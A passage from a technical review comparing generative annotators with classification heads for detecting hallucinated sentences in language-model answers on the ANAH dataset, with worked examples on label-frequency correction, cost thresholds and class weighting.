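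The same Flan-T5 model reached only 61.4% after training on a standard entailment dataset, and a related model with 11 billion weights, trained on 1.7 million entailment examples, reached 61.0%. MiniCheck used 35,000 examples, 14,000 of them synthetic. To make some of the synthetic examples, GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact in a claim that supported the fact only when combined. It then wrote one document containing all the sentences and another with one sentence missing.

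Both examples contain the same claim but have different labels. A model can't get both right by judging whether the claim sounds true, so training on this data favors reading the document over using stored knowledge. ANAH has no such pairs, and adding them would be an easy way to make a classifier rely more on the document.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes a newer system that uses its encoder only to check single claims. A language model with 7 to 9 billion weights first splits each response into these claims. An entailment encoder with 435 million weights then compares each claim with up to 31 overlapping pieces of the source. A claim's score is the highest probability of support from any piece minus the highest probability of contradiction from any piece.

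On news summaries, the encoder system's F1 was between 0.73 and 0.77, depending on which of three language models did the splitting. The same models scored between 0.32 and 0.59 when they judged the summaries themselves after writing out their reasoning. But their developers had not trained them for this task, and all three ran with weights rounded to 4 bits, which can hurt reasoning. The encoder system also flags a response as soon as one claim looks contradicted, which produces many false alarms, but these lower F1 only slightly when hallucinations are common.

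On biomedical questions, the encoder system lost its clear lead. Oukelmoun and colleagues suggest that the rival methods used biomedical knowledge from pretraining to judge what was plausible, but they didn't test this. If they are right, stored facts helped with a document-based task.

All these comparisons involve models with different pretraining. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) removed this problem by training encoders and GPT-style models in pairs, on the same data and with the same layer sizes. The two models in each pair differed only in the direction of attention and the training task. The encoders learned to fill in hidden words, and the GPT-style models learned to predict the next word.

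On MNLI, a large textual entailment test, an encoder with 150 million weights scored 89.2, while a GPT-style model with 400 million scored 88.2 and an encoder of that size scored 91.3. With equal pretraining, reading in both directions therefore helped more than doubling the model's size. But the largest pair had only a billion weights, and developers have put far more data and computing power into large GPT-style models than into encoders. Weller and colleagues expect large converted models to keep performing better wherever no encoder of similar size exists.

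It therefore makes sense to try an encoder first when the task is only to label English text as supported or unsupported. In tests by Abbes and colleagues, the 8-billion-weight Llama beat the best encoder by 0.9 to 3.7 points on three datasets and lost by 0.4 on the fourth. They estimate that it needed about 15 times as much computation per query as RoBERTa-large, the encoder that came closest to it on SQuAD 2.0. Using the encoder is therefore a large reduction in computation, though well short of the "up to 1,000x" in the paper's introduction.

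A billion-parameter backbone is easier to justify if the annotator has to name the kind of error. The Hugging Face model page *lettucedetect v2 taxonomy head* reports an F1 of 0.461 for a pair of small encoders that found and classified hallucinated passages, and 0.585 for a 2-billion-parameter generative model from the same project. ANAH also requires error types, and about 46% of its sentences are in Chinese, whereas MiniCheck's training data is all English. Ji and colleagues didn't report results for a small encoder, so it is unknown how much their 7B and 20B backbones improved on one.

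### A frozen backbone, LoRA or full training

An engineer can also choose how much of the backbone to change. With a frozen backbone, only the head learns, which for InternLM2-7B means 16,384 weights. LoRA keeps each pretrained matrix M fixed and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices:

M′ = M + B A

If M is 4,096 × 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. With a width of 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so together they have 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many as M. B starts at zero, so training begins with the pretrained model unchanged. Full training updates all of the model's more than 7 billion weights, and with AdamW it also stores a gradient and two running averages for each one.

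A frozen backbone can go surprisingly far. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, had Llama-2-13B summarize news, continue conversations and describe restaurants from supplied facts. Human annotators marked the hallucinated passages, and the researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's hidden states. The best probes combined several layers and a learned average over tokens:

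| F1 for finding responses with a hallucination | News | Conversation | Restaurants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random flagging at the best rate | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Probe, trained on real hallucinations | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Probe, trained on artificial ones | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The pretrained weights evidently compute something useful for this task before fine-tuning. Single-layer probes reached 95% of their best performance by layer 4, and probes on the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2 did not differ significantly. The larger model did better in ANAH, but Ji and colleagues apparently trained the whole backbone.

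However, probes trained on one task did poorly on the others, and the probe trained on artificial errors did no better than random flagging on restaurant descriptions. CH-Wang and colleagues say that the probes may have picked up quirks of each dataset, or that there may be no common hallucination signal to find. A frozen backbone seems a good choice when the texts are all of one kind, especially if the probed model also wrote the answer, because it has already computed the hidden states.

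Changing the backbone can adapt it better to the task, but it can also damage useful features. The danger is greatest at the start, when the head is still random. In the worked example with three-number hidden states, the classifier gave the Contradictory label a probability of only 0.22. The error that passes back into the backbone is the sum of the head's rows, each multiplied by its p − y:

0.61 (1, 0.5, 0.5) − 0.78 (0.5, −0.5, −0.5) + 0.14 (0, 1, 0.5) + 0.03 (−0.5, 0, 0) ≈ (0.21, 0.83, 0.76)

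Training moves h in the opposite direction, mainly lowering its second and third entries. A head with different random rows would have moved h in a different direction for the same sentence. Some of the early changes to the backbone therefore only adapt it to the head's random initial values, and they also alter the hidden states of texts outside the training data. Training on ANAH does nothing to preserve a feature that helps with contracts but not with encyclopedia articles. A common precaution is to train the head alone before unfreezing the backbone.

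Boizard, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues (2026), in *BidirLM*, measured this kind of loss while converting small language models into encoders. As they extended training on English text from 10 to 30 billion tokens, a Gemma model lost 7 points on Arabic retrieval and a Qwen model lost 2 points on code search. Averaging the new weights equally with the originals recovered much of the loss, and so did making 20% of the training data a mix of multilingual, mathematical and programming text.

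ANAH's training run is far shorter, at roughly 10 million tokens if the inputs use short excerpts, so it should do much less damage. LoRA limits the change further because its update B A can alter each matrix in only a few directions, but useful features may still be lost. Ji and colleagues report only one training setup, so there is no direct evidence on whether LoRA or a frozen backbone would have matched it on their data.

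### Letting the backbone read in both directions

Backward-only attention is a disadvantage when the document comes first. The backbone processes the list of Khayyam's surviving works before the sentence about the treatise, so it can't give the titles extra weight while processing the list.

Engineers can remove this limit by letting every token attend to every other. But the model was trained with the limit in place, so its weights may need some retraining. LLM2Vec, a widely used recipe from 2024, removes the limit, then hides some tokens and trains the model to predict each one from the hidden state of the token before it. It can then add contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together.

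The retraining seems important. When Boizard and colleagues removed the restriction only at the fine-tuning stage, results improved on retrieval and token labelling but got worse on XNLI, a multilingual entailment test. When they added training on hidden words, the models gained 0.8 and 2.7 points on XNLI. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that two-way attention alone can weaken a model's representation of the earlier text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that changing the software's "is_causal" setting is not enough by itself.

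A hallucination classifier may not gain much from two-way attention. Weller and colleagues retrained their GPT-style models to predict hidden words for 50 billion tokens, about five times as many as LLM2Vec used, and the MNLI scores barely changed. In tests by Abbes and colleagues, an LLM2Vec model scored 62.1% on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 86.4% for ModernBERT. The clearest successes are in search, where *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) reports substantial gains from two-way attention. Those gains may not carry over, because search systems compress each document into vectors without access to the query, while a classifier's last token can already attend to both the source and the sentence being checked.

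Pretraining on next-word prediction also has its own advantages. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) temporarily switched an encoder to next-word prediction while adapting it to biomedical text. This improved English results by 0.3 to 0.8 points and French results by 1.2 to 2.8 points. The benefit disappeared when they froze the lowest layers during the next-word prediction phase.

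Other methods leave the attention rule unchanged. *Causal2Vec* (2025) argues that many language models don't benefit from removing it, and instead has a small encoder summarize the text in one extra token for the large model to read. *Just Pass Twice* (2026) repeats the input, so every token in the second copy can attend to all of the first. For a hallucination classifier, it might be enough to repeat only the sentence, once before the document and once after. That would add about 20 tokens to an input of 450 and need no change to the model, but it remains untested on ANAH.

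Backward-only attention helps when a checker has to judge an answer while a model is still writing it. New words don't change the hidden states of earlier words, so the checker can reuse those states, whereas a two-way encoder has to process the whole text again. *LettucePrevent*, another Hugging Face page, compares detectors in this setting. A backward-only model with 68 million weights had an F1 of 0.389, compared with 0.286 for a two-way encoder of the same size and 0.356 for LettuceDetect's base model. All three scores are low, which suggests that judging unfinished text is hard with either design.

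## Written annotation and direct classification compared

Any backbone can either return four scores or write an annotation. Ji and colleagues got more accurate labels from written annotation than from scores, provided the annotator had the reference document. The difference in accuracy is large enough to matter in practice, but the output head may not be its main cause.

### How the dataset came about

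ANAH's 12,188 sentences come from 4,398 English and Chinese answers on 800 topics. Ji and colleagues chose many of these topics because the topics' names appear often in books. For each topic, a language model wrote ten questions answerable from the reference document. GPT-3.5 then removed questions without a definite answer in the document, and GPT-4 picked the best three of the rest.

The Chinese answers had more hallucinations than the English ones. When GPT-3.5 answered with the document, about 24% of the sentences were hallucinated in Chinese and 9% in English. When InternLM-7B answered without it, about 64% were hallucinated in Chinese and 57% in English.

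A person typically needs 20 minutes to annotate one answer, so GPT-4 drafted an annotation for every sentence. Undergraduates corrected the drafts, more experienced annotators reviewed the corrections, and specialists in language processing made a final check, accepting 85% of the samples and sending the rest back for more work. Starting from drafts saves a lot of time, but it probably biases the final labels towards GPT-4's judgments.

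### What the generative annotator writes

For each sentence, the generative annotator copies the relevant passage word for word, writes the label and, if the sentence is hallucinated, lists the words to replace or delete. For a No Fact sentence, it writes only the label.

The basic prompt mentions the label before the passage, while three of the four alternative wordings call for the passage first. The published annotations always put the passage first, so the training data probably did too.

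The passages that the 7B annotator copies as evidence are mostly genuine. About 95% of their four-token sequences also occur in the document. But the passages often differ from those that people chose. On RougeL, a measure of how much two texts overlap, the 7B annotator scored 58 out of 100 against the human annotations. GPT-4 scored 86, partly because the human annotations began as its drafts. A different passage can support the same label, so low overlap doesn't always mean bad evidence.

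The small model needed fine-tuning. With only a prompt, InternLM2-7B labelled just 12% of the test sentences correctly, because it followed the instructions poorly. The 20B version reached 63% and GPT-4 reached 87%, though GPT-4 was partly evaluated on its own work.

### The results

With the document, the annotators got these scores, in percent, on the two halves of the test set:

| Annotator | New topics, accuracy | New topics, F1 | Familiar topics, accuracy | Familiar topics, F1 |
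| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generative, 7B | 77.89 | 75.93 | 78.12 | 77.24 |
| Generative, 20B | 80.21 | 79.82 | 81.81 | 81.18 |
| Discriminative, 7B | 69.15 | 66.20 | 70.86 | 68.53 |
| Discriminative, 20B | 72.10 | 69.74 | 75.95 | 73.98 |

The generative annotator is 5.9 to 8.7 points more accurate than a classifier of the same size. Even the 7B annotator is more accurate than the 20B classifier, by 5.8 points on new topics and 2.2 on familiar ones.

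The overall difference of 7.0 points at 20B is hard to explain by chance in the choice of test sentences. With 1,564 sentences, its standard error is about 1.5 points. Sentences from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, which raises the standard error, but it would still be only about 2.5 points if all the sentences in an answer behaved identically.

Both kinds of annotator were more accurate on familiar topics, but the gain was larger for the classifiers (1.7 points at 7B and 3.9 at 20B) than for the generative annotators (0.2 and 1.6). The classifiers may rely more on what they learned about the topic in training and less on the document, though differences this small could be due to chance.

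### Which errors make up the gap

Ji and colleagues publish a confusion matrix for each 20B annotator, which counts how often each human label received each predicted label. In every cell below, the generative annotator's figure comes first and the discriminative annotator's second:

| Human label | Predicted No Hallucination | Predicted Contradictory | Predicted Unverifiable | Predicted No Fact | Recall |
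| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No Hallucination | 806 / 798 | 15 / 3 | 65 / 88 | 3 / 0 | 90.7% / 89.8% |
| Contradictory | 49 / 90 | 100 / 53 | 32 / 38 | 0 / 0 | 55.2% / 29.3% |
| Unverifiable | 90 / 149 | 22 / 11 | 351 / 306 | 2 / 0 | 75.5% / 65.7% |
| No Fact | 8 / 16 | 2 / 2 | 8 / 9 | 10 / 1 | 35.7% / 3.6% |

The generative annotator found 100 of the 181 Contradictory sentences, and the classifier found 53. The annotator also found more of the Unverifiable sentences (351 of 465, compared with 306 of 466) and more of the No Fact sentences (10 of 28, compared with 1 of 28).

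The totals differ by one because an Unverifiable sentence is missing from the generative annotator's matrix. The annotator's output for that sentence may have had no readable label. Counting it as an error gives 1,267 correct labels out of 1,564, or 81.01%, which matches the accuracy in the paper. The classifier labeled 1,158 sentences correctly, or 74.0%.

The generative annotator's lead is therefore 109 sentences, of which 47 are Contradictory, 45 are Unverifiable, 9 are No Fact and only 8 are No Hallucination. The two annotators were about equally good at recognizing supported sentences.

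The classifier makes more mistakes than the generative annotator almost entirely because it wrongly labels more sentences No Hallucination (255, compared with 147). The two make nearly the same number of other mistakes, 151 and 149 respectively. Ji and colleagues conclude that class imbalance affects the classifier more, since No Hallucination is by far the most common label.

That is probably only part of the explanation. Suppose we ignore the type of error and only ask whether each annotator flagged a sentence as hallucinated:

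| | Generative, 20B | Discriminative, 20B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinated sentences flagged | 505 of 646 (78%) | 408 of 647 (63%) |
| Other sentences wrongly flagged | 90 of 917 (9.8%) | 102 of 917 (11.1%) |

The classifier missed more hallucinations and also raised slightly more false alarms, so it was worse at telling hallucinated sentences from the rest. A lean towards the common label alone would have reduced false alarms. Making the classifier flag sentences more readily would catch more hallucinations but also add false alarms, and probably could not close the gap.

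The size of the gap also depends on how F1 is averaged. The published scores match the weighted average, which, calculated from the matrices, is 0.80 for the generative annotator and 0.72 for the classifier. The macro averages are 0.68 and 0.50, a gap about twice as large. But more than half of the macro gap comes from the 28 No Fact sentences, so a few different outputs on those sentences would change it a lot.

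A checker that returns only a verdict can miss more unsupported claims than another checker with the same overall score. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares a model that returns only a value from a fixed list with a leading general-purpose language model on 495 human-labelled claims. The two tied on overall score, but the verdict-only model accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while the language model accepted 14.1%. Because these are different models, the comparison can't isolate the effect of returning only a verdict, but it supports reporting missed hallucinations separately from accuracy.

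### Other differences between the annotators

The two annotators differ in their training targets as well as their output heads. The classifier is trained to predict one of four labels for each sentence. The generative annotator is also trained to reproduce the passage and the correction, so its training targets show where the evidence is and which words are wrong. In use, it copies the passage before generating a label, so the label can draw on the copied text.

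The training settings also let the generative annotator change more than the classifier. It received about twice as many updates, at four times the learning rate, so with AdamW its weights could move up to eight times as far. The ratio is the same if the batch sizes are per GPU. Ji and colleagues report only one group of settings for the classifier, so it may have needed more training.

The 20B generative annotator probably had extra training tasks too. The 7B version in the main comparison was trained only on annotation. Ji and colleagues also trained a 7B version on related tasks, such as writing questions and answers, and on several wordings of the prompt. It scored 78.41% on new topics and 81.42% on familiar ones, an average of 79.92%. They report that average as the result for their 7B annotator, next to 81.01% for the 20B one. The 20B figure is the average of its two scores in the main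 comparison, which suggests that the 20B annotator there had the same extra training.

If so, increasing the model size from 7B to 20B added only 1.8 points on new topics and 0.4 on familiar ones, and the 7B comparison is the fairer test of the two designs. Keeping the vocabulary head still has the advantage of allowing the extra tasks, because a model with only a four-label head can't be trained to write text.

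Written annotation is sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When the test instructions differed from those in training, the 7B annotator with extra tasks lost 6.4 points of accuracy on average. Training on several wordings reduced the drop to 0.4 points. A classifier avoids this problem because it always receives its input in the same layout.

The paper reports no repeated training runs, so we don't know how much the scores would vary with another random seed. The generative annotator also picks its words by random sampling, which adds some variation. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because it appears at both sizes and in both halves of the test set, but we can't attribute it to the head alone.

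A direct test would train three copies of the same model with equally well-tuned settings: one with the four-label head, one that writes only the label, and one that writes the passage and then the label. Comparing the two copies that write their answers would measure how much writing the passage first helps, and comparing the two that give only a label would measure the effect of the head. Nobody seems to have run this test on ANAH.

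### Annotating in phases

*ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) kept the generative design and split annotation into three dialogue turns. The annotator first decides whether the sentence contains a checkable fact. If it doesn't, the annotator labels it No Fact and stops. Otherwise, it extracts the relevant passages in the second turn. In the third, it chooses among the other three labels, with those passages repeated alongside the sentence in the prompt.

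They also made the annotator process each sentence 32 times with random sampling and took the most common label. This works because different runs may copy different passages. If x is the input, e the copied evidence and y the label, the chance of getting a given label in one run is

p(y | x) = Σ_e p(e | x) p(y | x, e)

Suppose the annotator copies the right passage with probability 0.7 and then writes the correct label with probability 0.9. If it copies a wrong passage, it writes the correct label with probability 0.2. A single run is correct with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, but the majority of 32 runs is correct with probability of about 0.98. If the annotator usually gets a sentence wrong, voting makes the final label more likely to be wrong.

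A classifier gives the same scores every time for the same input, so running it again adds no information. An engineer could train several classifiers and average their scores, but Ji and colleagues don't report doing so.

Gu and colleagues then used each annotator to label new answers and trained the next one on the old and new labels together. They started with the ANAH data. Next, they added answers from 13 more models to the same questions, and finally they expanded the data to 3,172 topics. The accuracies are percentages for a 7B model:

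| Stage | Sentences in the dataset | One run | Vote over 32 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, ANAH data | 12,188 | 81.67 | 84.85 |
| 2, more models | 209,241 | 85.15 | 88.18 |
| 3, more topics | 822,520 | 88.03 | 89.55 |

Gu and colleagues compare the phased 7B annotator's 84.85% with the earlier 20B annotator's 81.01% and credit the phased format for the improvement. But voting accounts for 3.2 points of the 84.85%. With one run per sentence, the phased 7B annotator scores only 1.8 points higher than the best earlier 7B annotator, which scored 79.92%.

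Even that difference is uncertain because the two studies may have used different test sentences. All the accuracies in the table are whole multiples of 1/660, which suggests a test set of 660 sentences instead of 1,564. A score of 82% on 660 sentences has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

Adding data produced a clearer improvement, 6.4 points with one run per sentence. The quality of the new labels also mattered. When the Stage 1 annotator labelled all the new data, final accuracy with voting was 86.36% instead of 89.55%.

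The improvement was smaller on datasets other than ANAH. From Stage 1 to Stage 3, accuracy rose from 79.85% to 81.54% on HaluEval, an English hallucination benchmark, and from 91.74% to 94.44% on HalluQA, a Chinese one. On ANAH, it rose by 4.7 points under the same voting procedure. Part of ANAH's larger gain could come from overlap with its test set. The Stage 2 data covers all 800 of ANAH's topics, so it may include other models' answers to the test questions.

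Gu and colleagues don't report results for an annotator that classifies sentences directly. Training on 67 times as much data might have helped such a classifier as much as it helped their annotator, particularly with the rare labels.

*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) extends written annotation with a model that also justifies its label and names one of six types of error. Language models made its 15,660 artificial training examples by inserting specific errors into supported text. On 519 checked examples from the same process, the version built on Qwen3-8B averaged 92.3% across the six error types and error-free text, while prompted GPT-4o scored at most 64.7%. On FRANK, an older collection of summaries with human error labels, it scored 77.2% and prompted GPT-5 scored 76.5%. The larger lead on the artificial examples therefore depended heavily on training and testing with the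 same kind of error.

### Ordinary classification, where a head often does as well

Studies of other text-classification tasks don't show a consistent advantage for written output. Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained several models in both ways on their two patent datasets. The written version produced a category name instead of an annotation with evidence. The table gives F1 scores for models that they trained both ways, with the better of two LoRA sizes for the head:

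| Model | Five classes, head | Five classes, written | 14 categories, head | 14 categories, written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.847 | 0.770 | 0.787 | 0.784 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.832 | 0.823 | 0.797 | 0.785 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.860 | 0.828 | 0.785 | 0.805 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.826 | 0.853 | 0.772 | 0.819 |

On the five-class data, the classification head did better with the three smaller models, while written output did better with Mistral 7B, by 2.7 and 4.7 points. Mistral is the only model in the table as large as the ones in ANAH. The advantage of written output there may reflect the training settings. The written versions used a LoRA rank of 64 and the heads used 8 or 16, so training could change the written versions more.

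The best head and the best written classifier in this group are almost tied on the five-class data, at 0.860 and 0.853. Yousefiramandi and Cooney tested the difference between a Llama 3B head and a written Mistral classifier on each dataset. If the two were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 24% of the time on the five-class data and 51% of the time on the other dataset. The models differ in size, so these tests are weak evidence about the effect of the output format.

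The heads were also less reliable to train. For the Llama 3B model, one of four runs failed on the five-class data and three of four failed on the 14 categories. A smaller, instruction-tuned Llama model scored about 0.60 on both datasets with a head, but 0.80 and 0.76 with written labels. On AG News, a dataset of news stories in four topics, one head failed and every other classifier scored between 0.91 and 0.93.

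The format of a written answer could matter more than the choice between written output and a classification head. With Mistral 7B, single-letter labels scored 0.753 on the five-class data and a structured list scored 0.850. On the 14 categories, switching from letters to a list raised F1 from 0.262 to 0.838, partly because the scoring software counted any answer it couldn't parse as wrong.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GenCLS++*, reached the opposite conclusion with a Qwen2.5 model of 7 billion parameters. They tried about ten kinds of prompt in training, tested each resulting model with the other kinds, and added reinforcement learning that rewarded correct labels. Their final classifiers beat published results for discriminative models on four public datasets. The figures are accuracies in percent:

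| Task | Discriminative, from earlier papers | Written, plain fine-tuning | Written, final method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | 94.10 | 93.70 | 94.50 |
| Purpose of an edit | 84.40 | 82.74 | 85.86 |
| App category | 62.98 | 61.18 | 64.91 |
| News topic | 59.46 | 60.83 | 64.04 |

Plain fine-tuning on written labels was less accurate than the discriminative result on three of the four tasks. The final method did better after a large search over prompts, but there was no comparable search for the discriminative models. He and colleagues took the discriminative scores from other papers and didn't train a head on their own Qwen model. The scores for apps and news come from a 2020 paper that predates the Qwen model. The study shows that careful tuning helps written classification, but it can't show that a head on the same model would be less accurate.

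### When writing the evidence helps

A hallucination annotator may have to find one title in a long document and compare it with the title in the sentence. Copying the relevant passage first separates the search from the comparison. Sorting patents or news stories by subject rarely depends on finding a single passage. This difference could explain why written annotation did so much better on ANAH than on ordinary classification.

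Some fact-checking classifiers avoid the search too. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), a study of biomedical claims, a small classifier, BioBERT, had a macro F1 of 0.560, while the best fine-tuned model that wrote evidence scored 0.483. Its results list the classifier as working from the claim alone, so the study doesn't test how well a classification head can compare a claim with a document.

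Written reasoning may not help with every task that involves comparing two texts. He et al. tested this on their edit data, where the model reads a sentence before and after a change and decides what kind of edit it was. With fine-tuning on written explanations, accuracy was 76.7% when the label came first and 71.4% when the explanation came first. After reinforcement learning, the best results were 85.9% for answering directly and 85.6% for explaining first. The two sentences are short and adjacent, so copying a passage into the explanation would save the model little work.

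Contracts are a harder test of this explanation because the model does have to search. Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, used a dataset in which a model decides whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention a statement. These verdicts closely match three of ANAH's four labels. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, both with the original vocabulary head. One learned to write only the verdict, and the other also learned to write quotations and a short explanation:

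| Training | Accuracy | F1 for finding the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.747 | 0.493 |
| Verdict only | 0.896 | 0.564 |
| Verdict, quotations and explanation | 0.797 | 0.556 |

The model trained on bare verdicts was 10 points more accurate. When the prompt asked for evidence, it cited some in 93% of cases and chose passages about as well as the other model. A model with only a four-label head could not have cited evidence, so writing a bare label is a useful middle option.

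The result doesn't carry over directly to ANAH. Human annotators corrected ANAH's evidence, but in the contract study language models wrote the quotations and explanations. About 80% came from the same Qwen model that was then fine-tuned on them, and the researchers kept only examples with the correct verdict. The model was therefore trained mostly on answers it could already produce. These examples also averaged about 1,300 characters, compared with 71 for the bare verdicts, so the verdict may have had little influence on the loss.

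The contract data also uses the same 17 statements for every contract, which gives about 420 training examples per statement. A model can learn what wording to look for with each one, and even a method that guesses from the statement alone gets 66% right. ANAH's sentences come from answers to about 2,200 different questions, so an annotator can't learn in advance what to look for with each claim and may benefit more from finding the evidence first.

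Nayakanti and colleagues trained each version with only one random seed, but a 10-point difference is large enough to make the bare label worth testing on ANAH. The test would require removing the passages and corrections from the training examples, but no change to the model.

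## Why the classifier misses rare labels, and what can be done

Ji and colleagues attribute the 20B classifier's overuse of the No Hallucination label to class imbalance and leave fixing it to later work. But both annotators learned from the same unbalanced labels, so imbalance alone can't explain the difference between them. The strength of the evidence each annotator gets from the document also matters.

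### What imbalance can explain

In ANAH's test set, 56.8% of sentences are No Hallucination, 29.8% Unverifiable, 11.6% Contradictory and 1.8% No Fact. Bayes' rule combines these frequencies with the evidence in an input x:

p(Contradictory | x) / p(No Hallucination | x) = [p(x | Contradictory) / p(x | No Hallucination)] × (0.116 / 0.568)

The ratio in square brackets is the strength of the evidence. If an annotator gets nothing useful from x, this ratio is 1 and No Hallucination is always the most probable label. Contradictory becomes more probable only if the evidence favors it over No Hallucination by more than 4.9 to 1. The threshold is 1.9 to 1 for Unverifiable and about 32 to 1 for No Fact. The classifier's recall falls as the threshold rises, from 66% for Unverifiable to 29% for Contradictory and 4% for No Fact.

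The same imbalance therefore does more harm to an annotator with weaker evidence. Suppose the evidence favors contradiction over support by 3 to 1 for the classifier, and by 10 to 1 for an annotator that has just copied the relevant passage. The classifier will pick No Hallucination and the other annotator will pick Contradictory, although both learned the same label frequencies.

If the probabilities are right, picking the most probable label gives the highest possible accuracy. When the evidence is weak, this means choosing the common label, but that is a poor rule for someone who mainly wants to find hallucinations.

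The classifier seems conservative in applying the Contradictory label. It applied the label to 69 sentences, although it was the correct label for 181, and 77% of those 69 uses were correct. The generative annotator applied it to 139 sentences, and 72% of those uses were correct.

The new head may also have trouble learning a rare label. Only about 200 of the roughly 10,600 training sentences are No Fact, so training pushes that label's row of weights away from a hidden state about 50 times for each time it pulls the row towards one. Mor (2025) studied this kind of training mathematically for linear classifiers on simulated data in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, and found that noise from the common classes comes to dominate the weights of the rare ones. Training pushes the rows of a vocabulary head in the same way, but those rows start from pretrained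 values.

The patent experiments of Yousefiramandi and Cooney may show a similar pattern. On the dataset with 14 categories, the classification head scored 1 to 3 F1 points higher on the common categories, while written labels did better on a few rare ones. They suggest that the written version benefited from having more trainable weights. However, the categories they name in this comparison don't match their list of the dataset's categories, so I would not rely much on the result.

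### Correcting for different label frequencies

An engineer can change how often the classifier picks each label without retraining it. Suppose the labels have frequencies π_old in the training data and π_new where the classifier will be used, but sentences with a given label look the same in both places. Only the frequency term in Bayes' rule then changes, so

p_new(k | x) ∝ p_old(k | x) × π_new(k) / π_old(k)

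Taking logarithms turns this into a shift of each score:

z′_k = z_k + ln(π_new(k) / π_old(k))

The correction amounts to adding four fixed numbers to the head's output, which is what a bias term does.

The sentence about Khayyam's treatise is a useful test. In the earlier worked example, with invented numbers, the classifier wrongly preferred No Hallucination to Contradictory by 0.61 to 0.22. Suppose we trained it with the label frequencies of ANAH's test set, and now use it only on English answers that the weaker model wrote without the document. Contradictory sentences are about twice as common there:

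| Label | Old frequency | New frequency | Old score | Shift | New score | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No Hallucination | 56.8% | 41.3% | 2.00 | −0.32 | 1.68 | 0.41 |
| Contradictory | 11.6% | 24.1% | 1.00 | +0.73 | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| Unverifiable | 29.8% | 32.9% | 0.50 | +0.10 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| No Fact | 1.8% | 1.7% | −1.00 | −0.06 | −1.06 | 0.03 |

Contradictory now narrowly wins, which is the correct label. The total probability that the sentence is hallucinated rises from 0.36 to 0.57.

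*Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out that this correction depends on the original probabilities being right. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) adds that a model may not have learned the label frequencies in its training data, and recommends estimating them from its predictions instead. This could matter for InternLM2. A head with a bias term, trained until its loss stops falling, gives each label an average probability equal to its frequency in the training data. InternLM2's standard head has no bias term, so its average probabilities may differ from those frequencies.

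The shift could also correct twice for the weaker model's higher hallucination rate. If the classifier has learned to recognize that model's style, it already assigns a higher probability of hallucination to its answers, and the shift would raise that probability further.

Some engineers set all the new frequencies equal, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. For the treatise sentence, this would raise the probability of No Fact from 0.03 to 0.33, just behind Contradictory at 0.37. Equal frequencies amount to counting a missed No Fact sentence as about 32 times as bad as a missed No Hallucination one. Few users would want that, because most No Fact sentences are harmless remarks. It makes more sense to specify directly how bad each kind of mistake is.

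### Setting a threshold from the costs

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule: choose the label with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a sentence is hallucinated, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the sentence has an expected cost of (1 − p) C_FP, and letting it pass has an expected cost of p C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

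p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, it is 0.25. Before any frequency correction, the treatise sentence has p = 0.36. With the three-to-one weighting, flagging it has an expected loss of 0.64 and passing it has an expected loss of 1.08, so the classifier should flag it, even though No Hallucination is the most probable label.

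An engineer can use both the frequency correction and the cost rule, because the correction accounts for how common each label is where the classifier is used, while the cost rule accounts for the consequences of its errors. The sentence's corrected p of 0.57 exceeds the threshold even when both kinds of error are equally harmful.

The calculated threshold may not work best in practice, because a model's probabilities are never exactly right. Lecture slides from SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich, recommend trying different thresholds on validation data and choosing the one whose errors do the least total harm. In their credit-risk example, the best threshold for one model was far from the calculated value of 0.75. ANAH probably has enough Contradictory sentences for such a search, but only 28 test sentences are No Fact, and a validation set of similar size would give little information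 about the best threshold for that label.

### Changing the training

Class weights are the simplest change to training. The loss for a sentence with label k becomes −w_k ln p_k, with larger weights for rarer labels. Suppose the true probabilities for some input are p_k. The weighted loss is then lowest when the model's output q_k satisfies

q_k ∝ w_k p_k

In an ideal model, class weights therefore have the same effect as adding ln w_k to the score for each label k after ordinary training. In a real model they can do more, because they also affect what the backbone learns. But the predicted probabilities no longer match the real label frequencies unless the engineer subtracts ln w_k from the scores afterwards.

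Large weights can also make training unstable. If the weights are inversely proportional to frequency, a No Fact sentence counts 32 times as much as a No Hallucination one. With a batch size of 8, a No Fact sentence appears in about one batch in seven, where it largely determines the update. Resampling, which repeats rare examples, spreads their influence over more batches. But the model would see each of the 200 or so No Fact sentences many times and might memorize them.

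Focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the model already gets right, whatever their label:

−(1 − p)^γ ln p

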